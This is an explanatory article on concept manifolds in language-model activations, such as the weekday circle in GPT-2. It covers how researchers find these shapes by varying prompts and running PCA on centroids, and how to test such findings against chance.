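# Concept manifolds in neural network activations, and how they are found by varying inputs and applying PCA

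## Activations, directions and curved representations of concepts

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied the lists that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, computes for the names of the days of the week. They isolated the part of these lists that encodes the day and plotted it. The seven days form a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.

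This weekday circle is a concept manifold, which is a curve or surface in the space of a network's internal numbers whose points correspond to the values of one concept. (Papers also call it a feature manifold or a representation manifold.) Researchers have found others for years, colours and the number of characters in a line of text, often by varying an input along the concept, recording the network's internal numbers, projecting them down to a few dimensions and checking whether the points come out in order. The shapes matter to interpretability, the effort to work out how trained networks do what they do, because much of that field has assumed that each concept has its own direction. But a plot doesn't show whether the model calculates with its circle of weekdays or whether the circle is a by-product that no later step uses. It also doesn't show whether the gap between Monday and Tuesday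 represents anything, such as Monday night.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and numbers their positions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, uses the prompt "Hello my name is Adam", where a start marker takes position 0, "Hello" position 1 and "Adam" position 5. The model looks up one vector for each token and another for its position, then adds the two. In the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers.

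The sum then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer and token position. For example, the activation at layer 7 on the token "Tuesday" in one run can be treated as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A concept value's centroid is the mean activation over all prompts that share that value, such as all prompts about Tuesday.

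Researchers often use four tools to work with activations. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both approximation errors and the use of too many vectors at once. Probes and SAEs don't change the model's behaviour, but patching and steering can. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with a value from another run to test what the replaced part causes. Steering moves an activation to a chosen point while the model runs to test how the output changes. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method, which is to average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones,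 and use the difference as a "truthfulness" vector.

### Features as directions

That recipe takes for granted that truthfulness is a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave this assumption its standard statement, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and an activation is a weighted sum

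$$x = a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2 + \dots$$

in which $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an argument from architecture. Most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, and a linear function can pick out a direction in one step.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems far fewer than a language model needs. But it has room for vastly more directions that are almost perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses such directions to store more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere, because each active feature also registers weakly as others. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any one time. Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff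 in tiny networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. As features became sparser, similar networks stored more of them on overlapping directions, at first in opposed pairs.

Representing concepts as directions suits features that are either present or absent, such as floppy ears in a photograph or Arabic in a text. It suits the days of the week less well. Seven unrelated directions could represent the seven days, but they would not capture that Tuesday is next to Wednesday. A single direction running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday.

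### From a direction to a small subspace

The repair that Engels and colleagues propose is modest. They keep the sum and let each term have more than one coordinate:

$$x = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + \dots$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the matrix $V_i$ maps it into a low-dimensional subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the subspaces of other features. For an ideal weekday circle, $f$ has two entries, $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$ for day number $k$, and $V$ maps the circle onto a plane in the 768-dimensional space.

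Any two one-dimensional features can be combined and called a two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it is irreducible. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of the coordinates turns it into two statistically independent parts, or into a mixture of parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they are independent, and dog breed, with one axis per breed, would be reducible because it is a mixture. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate carries information about the other, however the axes are rotated. For example, a point at the far right of a circle must be near the middle in height.

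*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) expresses the same idea but separates a feature's strength from its value. Each term becomes $\rho_f(x)\,v_f(x)$, where $\rho_f(x)$ measures how strongly feature $f$ is present in input $x$, and the direction of the unit vector $v_f(x)$, which lies in the feature's subspace, represents the feature's value. If $v_f$ is the same for every input, the formula reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

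"Linear representation" can refer to two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, which the weekday circle contradicts. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that several features combine by addition and a feature grows more intense by scaling. An early version of Engels and colleagues' paper set off an argument over this distinction, and Chris Olah conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the two. The circle is compatible with the second claim. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning its plane, every point on it is $r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, w)$, where the angle $\theta$ gives the day and the radius $r$ the intensity, and this whole term still adds to the terms for other features.

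Olah considers the mathematical claim, about addition and scaling, much deeper than the claim about one-dimensionality, and this seems right. Researchers would have to rethink how they interpret a network's weights if addition and scaling failed, but most of their tools survive if only one-dimensionality fails. For example, when the days of the week lie on a circle, the ray from the centre through Tuesday is still an ordinary direction that a probe can find and a steering vector can push along. But researchers can't tell from the probe alone that this ray is one of a family of rays through the circle. Olah suggests that if the family is real, "midnight on Tuesday" should land between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers don't yet agree on what "linear" means. Goodfire reserves the word for the view that concepts are directions with magnitudes, so "this representation is not linear" can be true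 in Goodfire's sense and false in Olah's.

### Concepts as spaces of values

To define the shape a feature makes within a plane, Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values together with a distance between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, the set is the interval from 1900 to 1999 and the distance is the absolute difference $|x-y|$. For dates in the year, the distance is $\min(|x-y|,\ 365-|x-y|)$, which makes 31 December and 1 January one day apart.

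The continuous correspondence hypothesis states that the network maps a concept's space of values into activation space continuously and one-to-one. Small changes in value therefore produce small changes in activation, and different values map to different points. If the set of values is also assumed to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges), then by a standard theorem the reverse map is continuous too. The image then has the same topology as the concept, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a closed loop. The mapping can stretch or bend the shape, but it cannot tear it or make it cross itself.

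For weekdays, the hypothesis is weaker than it seems. If the concept consists of just seven separate values, any seven distinct points satisfy it, in any order, because continuity doesn't constrain isolated points. The hypothesis becomes stronger when the concept has values in between, such as the hours of the week, or when it is combined with a claim about distance. Modell and colleagues add such a claim as a second hypothesis: over short ranges, the closer two values are, the more nearly their activation vectors point in the same direction.

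A manifold also has both an intrinsic and an extrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The extrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that the manifold occupies. A perfect circle has intrinsic dimension one and extrinsic dimension two, but the gap can be much wider. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They computed a centroid for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Six such directions captured 95% of the variance. The count alone fixes a position on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is one, but the curve occupies about six dimensions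 because it bends (or "ripples") more than it would need to just to keep the counts in order.

The same case shows how a linear probe can mislead. The character counts lie along a curve, yet a linear probe predicted them almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A linear probe can do this if the activations change steadily with the count along one direction, even if they curve in others. Similarly, height alone is enough to work out the step number on a spiral staircase.

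In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas by modeling an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds out of many. The earlier concept directions are the special case where each manifold is a ray. They offer this as a model to reason with, not as a claim about how networks work. In a footnote, they call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has established that real representations meet the strict mathematical definition. Several of these researchers work at Goodfire, which described the evidence for curved structure as "abundant and undeniable" in an essay. The two statements are compatible because many representations look curved and low-dimensional, but this doesn't establish that they are smooth and unbroken between the observed points.

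### Early history

The first detailed example came from an image model. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. The researchers drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and curvature, and recorded each neuron's response. As one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose, and together the ten covered the full range of orientations. Like the later method, the experiment varied the input along a known variable, but the researchers analyzed the results one neuron at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that had not been found by examining individual neurons.

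Researchers have found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to add modulo 53. For a long time it answered its training examples correctly but failed on all others, and PCA of the vectors representing the numbers showed no structure. When it began to answer unseen sums perfectly, the vectors formed a circle. A simplified network in the same paper suggests why the arrangement of the vectors should help. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, it will also get 5 + 9 right, even if that example wasn't in its training data. Liu and colleagues also point out that no projection method is guaranteed to find structure, so a PCA plot with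 no visible structure is only weak evidence that none exists.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out what a one-layer transformer does with such circles when it adds modulo 113:

1. The network places each number $a$ on several circles at once, at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network they analysed most closely relied on five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for $k = 14$, consecutive numbers stand about 45 degrees apart.
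2. Its middle stages take the angles of the two inputs, call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and combine their sines and cosines by the school identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and its twin for the sine. In effect, they rotate one angle by the other.
3. For every candidate answer $c$ the network adds up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five circles. All five terms reach their maximum together only when $c$ is the correct sum.

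Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. This is very strong evidence that the network uses those five frequencies, though it performed only this one task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats the account as settled and extends it to multiplication. Earlier analysts had found no tidy pattern for multiplication because they looked for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order. When the numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition, the pattern is sparse again. Whether a researcher finds a shape can therefore depend on which variable they use to order the points.

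In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked why a vision model uses about ten neurons to represent curve orientation when two could do it, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. They built a toy problem with many features spaced evenly round a circle and varied how finely the network had to distinguish neighbouring angles. The network tended to break the continuous range into separate units, which they called "emergent discretization". They described the results as extremely preliminary and suspected that the result in the finest-grained case might be due to a failure of training.

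The same year, Yedidia applied PCA to the 1,024 position vectors of GPT-2 and found a helix. Three dimensions explained about 90% of the variance in the smallest model, and the helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 versions. Engels and colleagues reasonably distinguish these vectors, which are fixed parameters tied to how GPT-2 numbers its tokens, from representations of concepts such as Tuesday, which the model has to recover from text. They also cite a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that Hanna and colleagues had found in a language model, but that had no causal effect on the model's answers. As far as Engels and colleagues know, their own circles for weekdays and months were the first circular representations of concepts in a language model shown to affect what it computes.

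## The procedure, from varied inputs to a tested curve

Engels and colleagues found their first weekday circle by grouping the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder, without looking specifically for days. Most later work starts from a concept whose values the researcher already knows. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, varied ages, temperatures, days and colours in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The method has about nine steps, and a careless choice at any of several steps can create a false shape or hide a real one.

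### Writing the prompts

The concept must have values that a researcher can list in order before looking at any activations, because the procedure tests whether the activations reproduce that order. Weekdays, years and character counts all qualify.

The next step is to write a template, a sentence with a slot for the value. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used one template per concept, with prompts such as "The month of the year is January", in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. One template gives one activation per month, so any quirk in how the model handles that sentence with a particular month stays in the data. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) filled 20 templates with each of the seven days, giving 140 prompts similar to "On Monday, she missed her train".

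Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled their prompts more tightly in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Each prompt gives the dates of a conference, say January 13 to March 13, and asks the model to complete an equally long interval that starts on May 13. They varied the three months independently and made ten versions with different names, nouns and dates, none of which affect the answer. They also required the swapped words to split into equal numbers of tokens to keep the months at the same positions, because position alone changes an activation.

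Tokenization can also confound comparisons between values of the same concept. All seven weekday names are single tokens in the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, but Gemma 2 2B tokenizes years digit by digit. As a result, Karkada and colleagues found similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which are each a century apart but share their last two digits.

It also matters whether the prompt mentions a day or asks for one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) used questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Gupta and colleagues found that the seven weekday names together have 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position of such questions, against 2% at the position where they read activations in their plain sentences. They preferred the plain sentences because a model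 about to output one of seven words may be in one of seven separate states for that reason alone.

### Choosing where to read

In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation on "Monday" in "On Monday, she missed her train" can't depend on the words that follow it. To test whether the time of day shifts the weekday activation, Gupta and colleagues had to put the time first, as in "It was late night on Monday."

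Different token positions can also carry different quantities. In "What day is two days after Monday?", the token "Monday" identifies the starting day, while the final position has to produce Wednesday. On such questions, Gupta and colleagues recovered the day perfectly at the weekday token from layer 2 of Llama's 32 layers. At the answer position, recovery was no better than chance at layer 2 and didn't rise above 80% until layer 18. In ordinary web text, the circle was sharpest on the weekday token, and a few tokens later its radius was roughly a tenth as large.

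There is no rule for choosing the right layer in advance. Engels and colleagues saw circles at many layers but not all, so researchers usually scan across layers. Searching this way makes any one good plot weaker evidence.

### Averaging into centroids

With $x_i$ for the activation on prompt $i$ and $S_v$ for the set of prompts that share value $v$, the centroid is

$$c_v = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{i \in S_v} x_i$$

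Arora and colleagues use an exact identity that makes clear what this average keeps. Call the three months in their prompts $A$, $B$ and $C$. Every activation splits into

$$x = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + \text{interactions}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all prompts and $h_A$ is the mean over prompts that share a first month, minus $\mu$. In other words, $h_A$ is a centroid after subtraction of the overall mean. The interactions are whatever remains, which is why the identity holds exactly.

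The separation works because the design is balanced, with every month appearing equally often alongside every other month. If a researcher took the Monday prompts from office emails and the Saturday prompts from party invitations, the difference between offices and parties would affect the centroids, and PCA might well display it as a difference between days.

Averaging also discards information. The correct answer in the conference task is $C + B - A$, wrapping around the calendar. If a researcher groups the prompts by first month, each group contains all twelve answers equally often, so averaging cancels any variation due to the answer. To see the answers arranged in a circle, the researcher has to group the prompts by answer. Wurgaft and colleagues do this when they average "two days after Monday" with "three days after Sunday".

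### The PCA formulas

Suppose there are $n$ centroids $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in a space of $D$ dimensions, with mean $\bar c$. Subtract the mean from each centroid and stack the results as the rows of an $n \times D$ matrix $X$. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X$$

and the principal components are its eigenvectors, the unit vectors $u_k$ that satisfy

$$\Sigma u_k = \lambda_k u_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

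The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the centroids along $u_k$, and $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is the share of the total that this component holds. Centroid $i$ has the coordinate

$$z_{ik} = (c_i - \bar c)\cdot u_k$$

on component $k$, and a plot of the first two components shows the points $(z_{i1}, z_{i2})$. The first $r$ components also give the best flat approximation with $r$ dimensions: $\bar c + \sum_{k \le r} z_{ik} u_k$ lies closer to the centroids, in total squared distance, than any alternative.

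Subtracting the mean matters because activations share a large common part, which would otherwise make the first PCA direction point mostly from the origin to the middle of the cloud. In the data of Arora and colleagues, this common part accounts for most of the activations' growth from layer to layer.

After their mean is subtracted, seven weekday centroids span at most six dimensions, so six components describe them completely, whether the model's activations have 768 numbers or 4,096. Software usually computes the singular value decomposition $X = U S V^\top$ rather than building the $D \times D$ covariance matrix. The columns of $V$ are the components, and $\lambda_k = s_k^2/n$, where $s_k$ is the $k$-th singular value.

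### Seven days, worked through

Number the days from Monday as $k = 0, 1, \dots, 6$ and let $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$. Place them on a circle of radius 2 in one plane, and add a smaller wave of radius 0.5 in a second, perpendicular plane, going round twice as fast:

$$c_k = (2\cos\theta_k,\; 2\sin\theta_k,\; 0.5\cos 2\theta_k,\; 0.5\sin 2\theta_k)$$

| Day | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Axis 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
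| Monday | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1.25 | 1.56 | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Wednesday | −0.45 | 1.95 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Thursday | −1.80 | 0.87 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| Friday | −1.80 | −0.87 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Saturday | −0.45 | −1.95 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| Sunday | 1.25 | −1.56 | −0.11 | −0.49 |

Every column sums to zero, up to rounding, so the data are already centered. Over seven evenly spaced angles, $\cos^2$ and $\sin^2$ each average one half, so the variance is $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$ on each of the first two axes and $0.25 \times \tfrac12 = 0.125$ on each of the others. The products of different columns average to zero, so the covariance matrix is diagonal and the four axes are the principal components. The first two components account for 4 of the total variance of 4.25, or 94%.

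A plot of components 1 and 2 shows the days as a regular heptagon in calendar order. Components 3 and 4 also give a regular heptagon, but its order is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, because each day advances two places round the circle. Someone who saw only that plot would conclude that the model puts the days in the wrong order. Components 1 and 3 give a parabola on which Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. It is worth plotting several pairs of components because the same seven points can look this different in each.

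Plotted in components 1 to 3, the loop rises and falls twice as it goes round, like the rim of a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) calls this shape a "Pringle". Faster waves like the one in this example appear in real data because people tend to write about equal intervals in similar ways, wherever they fall in the cycle.

Because the two variances are equal ($\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$), PCA determines the plane but not the axes within it, so any rotation of the heptagon is an equally valid output. The equality also means that a circle should show up as a pair of nearly equal eigenvalues. Storan and colleagues found that the first four eigenvalues fall roughly into two such pairs in a matrix of how often the names of the twelve months occur near one another in Wikipedia.

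Suppose instead that the model gives each day its own perpendicular axis, so that all seven points are equally far apart. If each axis has length $a$, all six nonzero eigenvalues equal $a^2/7$, so each component holds a sixth of the variance and any two hold a third. PCA will still output a plane, but rounding errors or noise left after averaging will determine which one. A 94% share for two components out of six is therefore evidence against this arrangement, while a picture of seven points around a centre is not.

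### Other ways to find the plane

Many researchers run PCA on all the individual activations instead of the centroids. When each value has equally many prompts, the covariance of all activations is the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

The first part is the covariance of the centroids, and the second is the average covariance of the prompts' activations around their own centroid. PCA on the centroids uses only the first part, whereas PCA on all the individual activations finds the directions of largest variance in the sum, which may have nothing to do with the concept.

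For example, Gupta and colleagues combined clock times with the seven days in their prompts and ran PCA on all the activations at the weekday token. The first component explained 19.5% of the variance, and 99% of that came from differences between hours. The weekday circle lay in components 2 and 3, which explained 13.5% and 11.5%. Averaging over the hours before running PCA would have removed most of the variance due to clock time. For the same reason, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which analyses a model's choices over the rounds of a game, averages across games first.

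Running PCA on all the activations does have one advantage. If the circle still appears in the top components, the concept accounts for much of the variation among individual activations, not only among their averages. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two methods by reducing all activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, then averaging them into centroids and fitting a curve.

A trained probe differs from both because it uses the labels, while PCA uses only the variance of the activations. The circular probe in Engels et al. is a linear map trained to send each day's activation as close as possible to $(\cos\theta_k, \sin\theta_k)$. A probe like this can find a circle that holds very little variance, but it can also produce a circle that isn't present in the activations. Some linear map sends the seven equidistant points to a regular heptagon in calendar order, and other linear maps send them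 to one in alphabetical order or any other order. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule this out, because the activation for a new prompt about Tuesday lands near the old ones and the map sends it to the same corner.

Engels and colleagues restricted their probe to the first five principal components to avoid overfitting. This helps only a little, because seven centred points span only six dimensions, so a probe on five can still fit almost any order. Their PCA plots are better evidence for the order, because PCA doesn't use the order to find its components.

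A probe can also succeed where there is no ordered curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested how three small open models represent the order of magnitude of numbers in text. Linear probes predicted it moderately well on held-out data, with the best $R^2$ between 0.54 and 0.69 depending on the model. But it took four or five principal components to explain 90% of the centroids' variance, and the centroids showed no clear progression from small to large.

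### How often order appears by chance

If the seven days were placed around a circle at random, the chance that they would be in calendar order is 1 in 360. There are $7! = 5{,}040$ ways to assign seven names to seven places. Rotating or reflecting the circle doesn't change the cyclic order, so we divide by 7 for the rotations and by 2 for the reflections, which leaves 360 distinct orders.

One chance in 360 is decent evidence for a single plot that the researcher chose in advance. It is much weaker for the best plot out of many. Someone who inspects four pairs of components at each of 32 layers has looked at 128 planes. If their orders were independent, the probability that at least one would show the calendar by luck is

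$$1 - \left(\tfrac{359}{360}\right)^{128} \approx 0.30$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so planes at neighbouring layers are not independent, and the formula gives the wrong risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a method that does not assume independence. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the entire analysis for each shuffle, and counts how often a shuffled run scores at least as well as the real one. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is one plus that count, divided by $B + 1$.

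For weekdays, the p-value can be calculated without running the shuffles. Each shuffle makes one of the 360 possible orders the correct one at random, and the search succeeds if any plane shows that order. If the search finds the calendar order, the p-value is the number of distinct orders found across all planes, divided by 360. If the same four orders appear in all 32 layers, the p-value is 4/360, or about 1%. If all 128 planes show different orders, it is 128/360, or about 36%, and the calendar plot is very weak evidence.

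The circular order of the weekdays is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Gupta and colleagues tested the order using distances in the full activation space, which avoids choosing a plane, and found the calendar order in every curve they fitted. In Llama it held at each layer from 2 to 28. Those 27 layers count as little more than one observation, but they also fitted curves in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. Three separately trained models would all match the calendar by chance only about once in 47 million tries. For months, a single plot is enough to rule out chance, because twelve points have nearly 20 million cyclic orders.

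Shuffling also gives a baseline for scores other than exact order. Storan and colleagues rotated the month embeddings from their Wikipedia data to match ideal circles as closely as possible and got an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The same fitting with shuffled month names gave 0.35, a score that a reader might otherwise have taken for a weak but real effect.

Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out order that comes from the input itself. Two lines of text with 41 and 42 characters may share most of their tokens, so even an untrained network could give them similar activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also suggests repeating the analysis on a network with random weights.

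### Four meanings of "continuous"

Researchers often describe these shapes as continuous, which can mean at least four different things. Seven isolated points on a circle are continuous in the weakest sense and perhaps in none of the others. Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday circle for all four, and it passed the ordering test but mostly failed the other three.

The weakest claim to test is that the sampled values lie in order along the curve. Bassi and Tomar compute the rank correlation between the values and their coordinates on the first component, which is enough for a fairly straight curve but fails when the curve doubles back. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, Modell and colleagues linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that kept the graph connected. They then ranked the points by their distance along these links from the mean activation for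 1900. The ranking matched the true order with a Spearman correlation above 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order.

For a closed loop, which has no starting point, Gupta and colleagues look for the shortest round trip through all the centroids. In the worked example, the trip in calendar order has length 13.3, while a trip that visits every second day has length 22.9. For seven equidistant points, all 360 round trips are equally long, so the test can't single out calendar order.

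A stronger claim is that intermediate inputs land between their neighbours. Testing this requires inputs with intermediate meanings. Engels and colleagues used "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations onto a plane they had fitted using only the weekday names. If the circle represents time, the early version should shift towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday.

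Any added words will move the activation somewhat, so a shift in the right direction isn't enough. As controls, Gupta and colleagues added phrases such as "notably dusty", with the same number of tokens as the time phrases, and compared the angles. They also moved the activation part of the way towards the next day and checked whether the model then predicted a later hour for, say, a train's departure. The test is easier with years or temperatures, since a researcher can hold back some of the values and check whether their positions can be predicted from the rest. Karkada and colleagues did something similar with word embeddings, training a linear probe on 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and testing it on the other years.

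The third claim is that natural text fills the gaps, which contrived phrases alone can't show. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They cut each excerpt to 16 tokens, ending in a weekday. They fitted the weekday plane on about a third of the excerpts and projected the rest onto it.

The raw activations are hard to interpret because "Monday" in a press release and "Monday" in a shop's opening hours can be far apart for reasons unrelated to the day of the week. The researchers therefore replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, giving seven versions with identical preceding text, and subtracted the mean of the seven activations from each. This removes any shift that the context adds equally to all seven days. Points that still lie between two days after the subtraction are much better candidates for intermediate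 values.

The fourth claim concerns behaviour, namely that the model's output changes gradually as its activation moves along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the centroids, steer the model along it in small steps and record the probabilities of the possible answers. They measure the change between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance:

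$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \rVert$$

If equal steps along the curve change the output by roughly equal amounts, the behaviour is gradual. If the output barely changes near each day and then jumps, the curve connects separate states.

Gupta and colleagues add a local version of this test. They compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a late activation with respect to the early one they are steering, and use its size to measure how sensitive the network is at each point. In both versions, the layer where the researcher intervenes matters a great deal. Close to the output, a small change in the activation translates almost directly into a small change in the probabilities, so gradual behaviour there is weaker evidence that the model treats intermediate points as intermediate values.

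### Practical traps

The first component often encodes something other than the concept's order. In GPT-2, it is an "intensity" direction for days, months and years. The circles appear in components 2 and 3, with intensity as the radius, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole structure is a cone. For US states in Gemma 2 2B, the first component separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their plots. Modell and colleagues scale every activation to length one before running PCA, which removes much of the variation in intensity. Dropping a component after seeing the plot is often justified, but it is another choice to count in the chance calculation.

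Two-dimensional plots can also hide bending. When Modell and colleagues replotted Engels and colleagues' weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, the circles rose and fell along the third component, as the saddle in the worked example does. Three dimensions may not be enough either. Gurnee and colleagues needed one plot for components 1 to 3 and another for 4 to 6 to show their character-count curve, and *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* checks pairs of components because a three-dimensional view can distort the distances between centroids.

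"May" is both a month and a common verb. Karkada and colleagues converted their Wikipedia text to lower case before computing word embeddings, which merged the two into one word whose vector was separated from those of the other months. They left May out when computing the components. Storan and colleagues instead tried to count only the uses that refer to the month. In a language model, the problem largely disappears when the prompt makes the meaning clear, as "The month of the year is May" does, but it can return when researchers give the model words without context.

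Averaging activations can hide clusters. In the worked example, suppose an ambiguous prompt makes the model represent Monday half the time and Wednesday the other half. The mean of those activations lies at Tuesday's angle, with a radius of 1.25 instead of 2, although no activation is near it. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem with prompts that were ambiguous between two days, and analysed the two clusters separately. Bassi and Tomar warn that centroids can form a tidy line even when the individual activations are scattered or split into groups. The simplest check is to plot the individual activations on the axes found from the centroids.

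A large first component can also mislead when one centroid lies far from a tight cluster of the others, because that arrangement always produces a dominant first component. Bassi and Tomar report that bracket depth (how many brackets are open at a given point in a text) forms a one-dimensional manifold, because the first component holds more than 90% of the variance among the centroids at middle to late layers. But in the Gemma 2 2B layer they show in detail, depth 0 points in a direction of its own while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes "no open bracket" from "some open bracket", but much weaker evidence for a graded curve on which depth 6 lies between 5 and 7.

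## Days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

Gupta and colleagues call the weekday circle the canonical example of a concept manifold, although they dispute part of its usual interpretation. It became the standard case because Engels and colleagues defined when a feature needs two dimensions, found the circle with a search that used no information about days, and then altered it inside running models to see whether the answers changed to match.

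### When a feature needs two dimensions

To define irreducible features precisely, Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function $f$ that maps some of a model's possible inputs to lists of numbers. A two-dimensional weekday feature, for example, maps each occurrence of a weekday name to a point in a plane. Over a large body of text, these points form a cloud whose shape determines whether the feature is reducible.

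To check, rotate the cloud with an orthonormal matrix $R$, shift it by a constant $c$, and split the resulting coordinates into two groups:

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

The feature is reducible if some choice of $R$ and $c$ makes the distribution of points either separable or a mixture. It is separable if

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

which means that $a$ carries no information about $b$. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud is always separable, because its coordinates become independent once the axes line up with its long and short directions. The distribution is a mixture if

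$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

where $\delta(b)$ puts the whole of the first part at $b = 0$ and the two parts never overlap. In a plane, this means that a fraction $w$ of the points lie exactly on one line and the rest lie off it.

Under this strict definition, the seven weekdays would be a mixture if each day had exactly one point. The line through Monday and Tuesday would hold two sevenths of the probability (if all days are equally common), and the other five days would lie off it. A continuous circle avoids this because a line crosses it at no more than two points, which have zero probability. So calling the weekday circle irreducible requires either points between the days or a softer definition.

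### The two scores

Engels and colleagues soften the definition with two scores. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b)$$

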